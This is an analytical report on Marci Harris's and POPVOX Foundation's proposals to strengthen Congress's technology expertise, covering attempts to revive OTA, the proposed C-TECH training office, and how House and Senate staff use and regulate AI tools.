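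### The attempts to bring OTA back

Congress came closest to restarting OTA in 2019, when the House approved $6 million for it. The appropriations committee had approved the money by voice vote, but the final law for fiscal 2020 did not include it. It would have been a modest start, enough for fewer than 30 people at GAO's current average cost.

Mark Takano, a California Democrat, also introduced a bill that year to update OTA and rename it the Congressional Office of Technology. It had 51 cosponsors, including one Republican. When supporters brought it back in the next two Congresses, the number fell to 31 and then to 11. Republican senator Thom Tillis led a Senate version twice, but his staff said in 2025 that he didn't plan to lead it again.

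Requests for money were no more successful. Takano (2024) asked House appropriators for another $6 million or, failing that, a follow-up to the NAPA study. Takano, Beyer and Casten (2025) asked for the same amount in a letter that 34 House Democrats supported. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee, which had been willing to fund OTA seven years earlier, voted 34 to 28 for the bill that would cut GAO's funding by almost a quarter (*Committee Approves FY27 Legislative Branch Appropriations Act*).

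Interest picked up again in the autumn of 2026. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, and Tudor (2026), in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, argued for rebuilding Congress's technical staff. Both wrote for left-leaning magazines, so they were unlikely to win over many Republicans. In late October, Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) announced a new push for the Congressional Office of Technology. This was more promising because it included a Republican, Jay Obernolte, while the previous two House versions had only Democratic sponsors. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, reported the bill's introduction a few days later.

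The bill's timing was poor because the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then expires. Even if this one became law, the office would still need an appropriation, which OTA has lacked since 1995.

Supporters also must consider whether members would use the office. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that members would turn to a well-designed OTA first and bring it their questions early. Kosar couldn't recall any member asking him to explain a proposed regulation during his time at CRS, which suggests this won't happen by itself.

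### Future Congress and Harris's place in the debate

Many of the groups behind these ideas came together in 2018 as Future Congress, a self-described "resource hub" for improving science and technology expertise in Congress. More than 20 organizations from across the political spectrum joined at the launch, a few months after the Facebook hearings. FedScoop's *Future Congress will 'facilitate better coordination' between advocates for tech expertise* lists as members Demand Progress, Lincoln Network and TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices for a year. MeriTalk also lists the Federation of American Scientists, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Library Association and groups from four universities.

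The coalition wanted stronger committees and support agencies, a solid technology assessment program, better staffing and more modern computer systems. It planned to hold events and collect research, but it would not endorse legislation.

Future Congress's members disagreed about OTA. Demand Progress wanted to revive it, while others preferred other solutions. Graves, a cofounder, told FedScoop it would be "shortsighted" to judge the coalition only by whether OTA returned. MeriTalk reported that Future Congress had called for OTA's reinstatement. Graves's account is more likely to be right, since he was describing his own coalition and it had other aims that didn't depend on OTA.

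Future Congress is probably dormant. Its website still offers to support the House Select Committee on modernization, which closed in 2022. Some of its members still work on the issue under their own names. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, supports the Congressional Office of Technology bill.

No known public statement by Harris supports or opposes reviving OTA, and no known record shows that she, POPVOX Inc. or POPVOX Foundation joined Future Congress. The foundation didn't exist in 2018, and the press named only some of the founding groups, so the company could have joined without appearing in the coverage.

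Harris has ties to people in the coalition. Miesen and Manley thank her, Graves and Schuman for sharing views on technology assessment and congressional capacity or reviewing a draft of their report. Schuman later worked with POPVOX Foundation, which also works on AI in Congress with Demand Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (formerly Lincoln Network). These ties do not mean that she shares Schuman's support for an independent office.

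Harris's defense of GAO's budget would help STAA, but she would put new money into committee staff first. That wouldn't rule out a new OTA, since the old one worked mainly for committees and needed staff there who could use its reports. C-TECH, the office her foundation proposed in March 2026, would train Congress to use technology and AI, which is a different job from OTA's. Her colleague Wilson compared the need for it to the needs that led Congress to create CRS, CBO and GAO.

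## Harris's proposals for tools, training and AI inside Congress

Harris has worked more on the technology Congress itself uses than on OTA and its would-be successors, which are meant to give Congress better advice about technology. Her first big proposal, made in 2019 with Abernathy and Esterling, was a House Technology Working Group.

### The House Technology Working Group

The House has 441 member offices, counting its six nonvoting members, and 20 committees. In a company of that size, a central IT department would choose the software and make everyone use it. Brookings' *Modernizing congressional tech will require old fashioned collaboration* says that can't work in the House, because members and committee chairs control their own operations and no administrator can overrule them. Each office chose its own tools and rarely discussed them with the others. The paper describes this lack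 of coordination as the biggest single cause of the House's technology problems.

In *Why the House needs a new technology working group*, Esterling, Abernathy and Harris proposed a group that would have relied on persuasion. It would have included House members, staff from their offices and committees, and the officials who already run parts of the House's technology. Smaller task forces would each have taken a subject, such as cybersecurity or committee technology, and a leadership council would have set priorities.

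The American Political Science Association's *Congressional Reform Task Force Report* (2019) describes how the task forces would test new tools through pilot projects. An office could volunteer to try a tool while a task force, with its own coordinator and project managers, studied how well it worked. The task force would compare results across offices and publish recommendations, which any office could ignore. Relying on volunteers made the plan easier for members to accept, but it would also have skewed the results, since offices that volunteer are probably more comfortable with technology than the rest.

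The proposed working group was modeled on two earlier House projects. One published machine-readable data about bills, and the other gave advocacy groups a single channel for sending constituents' messages to Congress. Both had a narrow goal that outsiders badly wanted. The working group's job would have been much broader, so the earlier projects' success is only mildly encouraging.

The Select Committee accepted the diagnosis, and its chapter on technology, *Modernize and Revitalize House Technology*, explains the three pacing problems and credits Harris and her coauthors. The committee's final report, in October 2020, made 97 recommendations but listed the working group only "for future consideration."

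The House instead did something closer to the paper's long-term plan, which was for the Committee on House Administration to eventually have a permanent technology subcommittee. Since 2023 the committee has had a subcommittee on modernization, which has a wider remit. The House also tests software with a group of member offices, but only software it has built or approved. The Committee on House Administration (2025) concluded that letting offices test any software they liked would raise serious cybersecurity concerns.

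Poor coordination was not the only obstacle, since the House could move quickly without a working group when it had no choice. In an interview on FEDtalk's *Congress as First Branch, Once Again*, Harris recalled that some changes she and Schuman had sought for ten years, including digital filing of bills, came "over a weekend" during the pandemic.

### Why Harris wants Congress to use AI

Within months of ChatGPT's release, Harris was arguing for AI inside Congress. In *Bots in Congress*, a February 2023 article that POPVOX excerpts on its website, she, Graves and Schuman saw a clear opportunity to free staff from communications work and routine office tasks. They compared the likely gain to that from typewriters and computers.

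By July 2025 Harris was proposing a more ambitious use of AI. She said on the podcast Rewiring the American Edge that policymakers should talk through policy options with AI models (*AI in Policy with Marci Harris*, 2025). This would also teach them about the technology, because they could compare products from different companies, find their limits and look for bias.

Harris's team was building a prototype called Policy Sandbox. A staffer describes an idea for a law, and the software searches a library of CRS, GAO and CBO reports for relevant passages, which the AI model uses in its answers. The staffer also answers questions about what their boss has said on the subject, which committee the boss sits on and how the policy should work in practice. The software then produces a memo for the staffer to take to the House's drafting lawyers. Harris left out drafting bill text because she thought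 AI was not ready for it. By her account, the lawyers said the memos would help because staff don't always understand what they are asking for.

Such a tool could be useful early on to the House member who wants to regulate "highly capable" AI. It could prompt her to specify whether she means models trained with a lot of computing power or models that can do dangerous things, and find GAO's work on generative AI. It would be less help with questions the support agencies haven't studied.

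Harris also hopes that AI "agents", programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, will help with oversight by reading some of the data that agencies publish. Early advocates of open government expected citizens to do this, but most people don't want to spend their free time on it, and there are now fewer journalists to do it for them.

Wilson (2025) told a House subcommittee in *The Future of Constituent Engagement* that Brazil already uses AI to read public comments. Some bills there attract tens of thousands of comments, and software groups similar arguments so that lawmakers can see the main points for and against. POPVOX Foundation and four partners tried something similar when they asked civil servants who left the US government in 2025 which laws and rules needed fixing. They received only dozens of responses, which a person could have read in a day or two, so the Brazilian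 case is better evidence that AI helps.

It is unclear how much time AI would save congressional staff. Sydney Broome, press secretary to a Louisiana Democrat, estimated that it saves her three or four hours a week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), though her estimate covers only her own press work. Wilson told the subcommittee that a chatbot at the European Parliament had cut the time for finding and analyzing documents by 80%, but the figure comes from Anthropic, which supplies the underlying model.

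Harris's argument also depends on what staff do with the hours they save. Another press secretary, whose office limits AI, told the reporters that with looser limits it "could churn out so many op-eds". Lobbyists and advocacy groups are also using AI to contact Congress, so staff may spend some of the saved time answering more mail.

### What the rules allow and how many people use AI

The House's AI guidance grew out of a private 2024 meeting attended by about 150 chiefs of staff. Staff may use AI to help write a bill, but a person must finalize it. Staff may not enter sensitive information, make deepfakes or use AI for personnel decisions. They can draft a reply to a constituent with a chatbot as long as they don't identify the constituent. This restriction rules out much of the help AI could give with individual cases, such as a delayed veterans' benefit, where the personal details matter.

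In the summer of 2025 the House bought 6,000 licenses for Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside Word and Outlook. Offices could sign up from January 2026, and by August roughly half the licenses were in use, about one for every three House employees. The share of staff who use AI may well be higher, because the House also allows ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and some staff have personal accounts.

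The Senate allows Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini but not Claude. Its sergeant at arms requested $2.8 million for AI licenses for fiscal 2027 and said in April that her team was checking the risks of about 40 more tools, according to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026).

Individual offices set their own limits within these rules. Some members have banned AI altogether. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, lets her staff use it for everything except final products such as speeches. She requires them to take training and has their work checked without notice.

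Neither chamber had formally approved AI agents when Wilson reviewed the subject in spring 2026 in *Keeping Pace*, the foundation's newsletter for congressional staff. Defense Department employees had built more than 103,000 of them in about five weeks. Many of those may be of little use, but the contrast is a good example of Harris's inter-branch pacing problem, because the staff who will have to oversee the Pentagon's agents have no approved way to try one at work.

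### Training and the C-TECH proposal

POPVOX Foundation trains congressional staff one office at a time. Wilson told Tews (2026) in *Can Congress Use AI?* that staff at large briefings are often too embarrassed to ask what they want to know. She holds her sessions around an office's conference table. She starts with the chamber's rules and the office's policy, then explains what a language model is and how to write a good prompt, and runs the approved models live so staff can see how the answers differ. Many people she meets have never used ChatGPT.

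In March 2026 Wilson testified for the foundation and asked House appropriators to create a permanent office for this work, the Congressional Capacity and Technology Office, or C-TECH. She made two other requests.

| Request | Amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| C-TECH | $1,000,000 | Six staff to train House members, their aides and committees, hold office hours and write guides |
| Experimentation fund | $650,000 | One year of AI trials at eight support offices, including $250,000 for CBO and $100,000 for CRS |
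| Faster technology approval | $500,000 | More security reviewers and a system that matches each review to the tool's risk |

C-TECH would be an independent, nonpartisan office serving only the House. Wilson modeled it on the House's whistleblower office, which also began as a small unit doing a job no existing office did. The House has an AI "center of excellence", but by her account it has no staff or money of its own.

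The budget looks tight. At GAO's average cost per employee, $1 million would pay for fewer than five people. Even with six, each would cover about 77 offices and committees, so at two visits a week a full round would take about nine months. In that time, AI products change a lot and many congressional aides change jobs. C-TECH would probably have to rely more on group sessions and written guides than the foundation does now.

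The experimentation fund would require each office to compare at least two products, so that the office doesn't commit to one too early. Staff who do the office's main work would run the trials, because they would have to use the result.

The third request concerns slow approvals. In February 2025 the foundation submitted a free chatbot it had built for new congressional staff, and by December the House had neither approved nor rejected it. Wilson said that waits of more than a year are common and that some applicants never get a formal answer. She wanted quick reviews for minor updates and for tools with a good security record elsewhere, and full reviews for anything that handles members' or constituents' data. This is sensible, though reviewers would have to watch for "minor" updates that give an AI product access to new data.

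No public record shows that Congress has created or funded C-TECH. As of July 30, 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed no full House vote on the fiscal 2027 legislative branch funding bill.

### The case against, and the replies

In the summer of 2026, the office of Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment's summary began with garbled text and the words "Claude responded" because a staffer had pasted in a chatbot's answer without cleaning it up. Luna was unbothered, and the staffer had broken no House rule.

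In response to worries about errors, Harris said that members remain responsible for whatever goes out under their names. They already read speeches that interns and aides draft for them, she said, and should treat AI's work the same way. The principle is right, but in Luna's case nobody seems to have read even the first line. AI can also make mistakes that are harder to spot than garbled text, such as citing a bill that doesn't exist.

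CRS has taken the opposite approach. In March 2026, the acting Librarian of Congress asked appropriators for $5.4 million for an AI system and told them that CRS could not accept a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson replied that no AI system can meet that standard, so the money would be wasted. She is right that CRS can't wait for a perfect system, but CRS has reason to be stricter than a member's office. Congress relies on it partly so that staff don't have to check everything themselves. CRS could reasonably use AI for first drafts of bill summaries and have its analysts check each one.

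Confidentiality is a more immediate problem, because most of the staff interviewed for The Philadelphia Inquirer's article did not know the rules. One Republican aide had put years of text messages and all his phone contacts into a personal Claude account. Nobody could name a case in which either chamber had punished someone for misusing AI. The best argument for C-TECH is that staff are using the tools with or without training. But Wilson's plan gives C-TECH no power to enforce the rules, and training won't stop people who knowingly ignore them.

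Using AI also makes Congress more dependent on companies it regulates. Microsoft supplies Copilot and delivers the training that the House began offering in February 2026. Copilot can also limit what staff write, because the House's version won't generate criticism of a party or politician. That restriction may be wise for taxpayer-funded software, but it is awkward in a legislature. Wilson recommends comparing products and avoiding long contracts. A House training office would also help, because its staff would have no reason to favor Microsoft.

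Harris's claim that using AI will improve lawmakers' judgment about it is the least certain part of her case. No known study has tested whether lawmakers who use AI make better decisions about it. Someone who uses a chatbot every day will learn that it makes things up and that products differ, which is useful when writing rules for AI in schools or benefits offices, but they won't learn whether computing power is a good measure of danger. Wilson recalls that one of the most common early uses in Congress was inventing bill titles that form catchy acronyms. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama asks ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives and likens it to talking to an expert, though he knows it may be wrong.

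Harris has a commercial interest in these proposals because she runs POPVOX Inc., which offers lawmakers a set of office tools called LegiDash. Her company and the foundation also share people. Anne Meeker, who helped start the foundation and later became a managing director there, has returned to the company to build AI tools for state and local governments, according to POPVOX. The project that gave advocacy groups a single channel to Congress was also the kind of reform that helped companies like Harris's, which has delivered millions of messages to lawmakers.

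C-TECH itself raises little concern of this kind. It would teach staff to use tools the House had already approved and take over work the foundation now does. Faster approval raises more concern, because it would help any small supplier, and the foundation's own chatbot was awaiting approval when Wilson made the request. The chatbot is free, and the delays affect others too, so the request may still be a good one. House officials should check the approval times against their own records before acting on it.

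### *Reconstitution*

Harris's book *Reconstitution* (2026) has been listed under two subtitles. Harvard's Ash Center uses *A Governing Blueprint for the AI Era* and describes the book as forthcoming. Booksellers use *A Blueprint for American Governance in an Age of Acceleration* and list the publisher as Ideapress Publishing. One listing gives a date of June 30, 2026, and marks the book out of stock, while another gives a release date of August 11. The book may be out by now, but there is no firm evidence of this.

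The publisher's description is broader than her work on Congress. It describes the present as a possible "Third Founding" of the United States and compares the Constitution to source code that needs reworking to run on modern hardware. It also promises an "outcomes-driven framework" for government but doesn't explain it.

Harris described such an approach in her July 2025 podcast interview. Committee members would first agree on what they wanted to achieve and how to measure it. They would use AI to generate policy options and run scenarios, then write a law that set the goal and let each state pursue it in its own way. States would report their results in a standard form so Congress could see what was working, spread the best ideas and adjust the law.

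This could work well for something like job training, where states can try different programs and compare how many people find work. It is a poor fit for the most advanced AI systems, because a company that releases a model in one state has in practice released it in all of them, so there would be little to compare. And if the goal is to prevent a rare disaster, the results could look perfect every year until the disaster happened.
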